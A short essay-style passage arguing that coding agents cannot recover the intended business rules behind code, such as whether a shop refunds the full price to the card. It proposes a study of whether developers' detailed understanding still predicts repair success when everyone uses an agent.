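The student's argument is more convincing for details of the code than for what the code was meant to do. An agent can find every line that uses `order.total` faster than a person can, so there is little point in memorising them. But it can't tell from the code alone whether the shop meant to refund the full price to the card. If nobody remembers the rule or wrote it down, the agent may treat a fault as the intended behaviour, and the developer will have no basis for correcting the agent. Someone also has to decide whether the agent's repair is acceptable, and answer to customers if it isn't.

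A fair test of how much a detailed understanding of code still matters would let developers use agents for repairs too. Developers could build a feature, some by hand and some with an agent, and answer questions about it a few months later. They would then repair and extend it with a current agent, and researchers would use hidden tests to count the remaining faults. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who understood their code better also extended it more successfully without an agent. If better understanding no longer went with better results when everyone had an agent, that would be good evidence that detailed understanding matters less than it used to.

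The test would need some faults that look intentional, like the full refund to the card, because an agent might find the obvious ones without help. Giving half the developers a written record of the design reasons would also show whether the record can make up for what people have forgotten.
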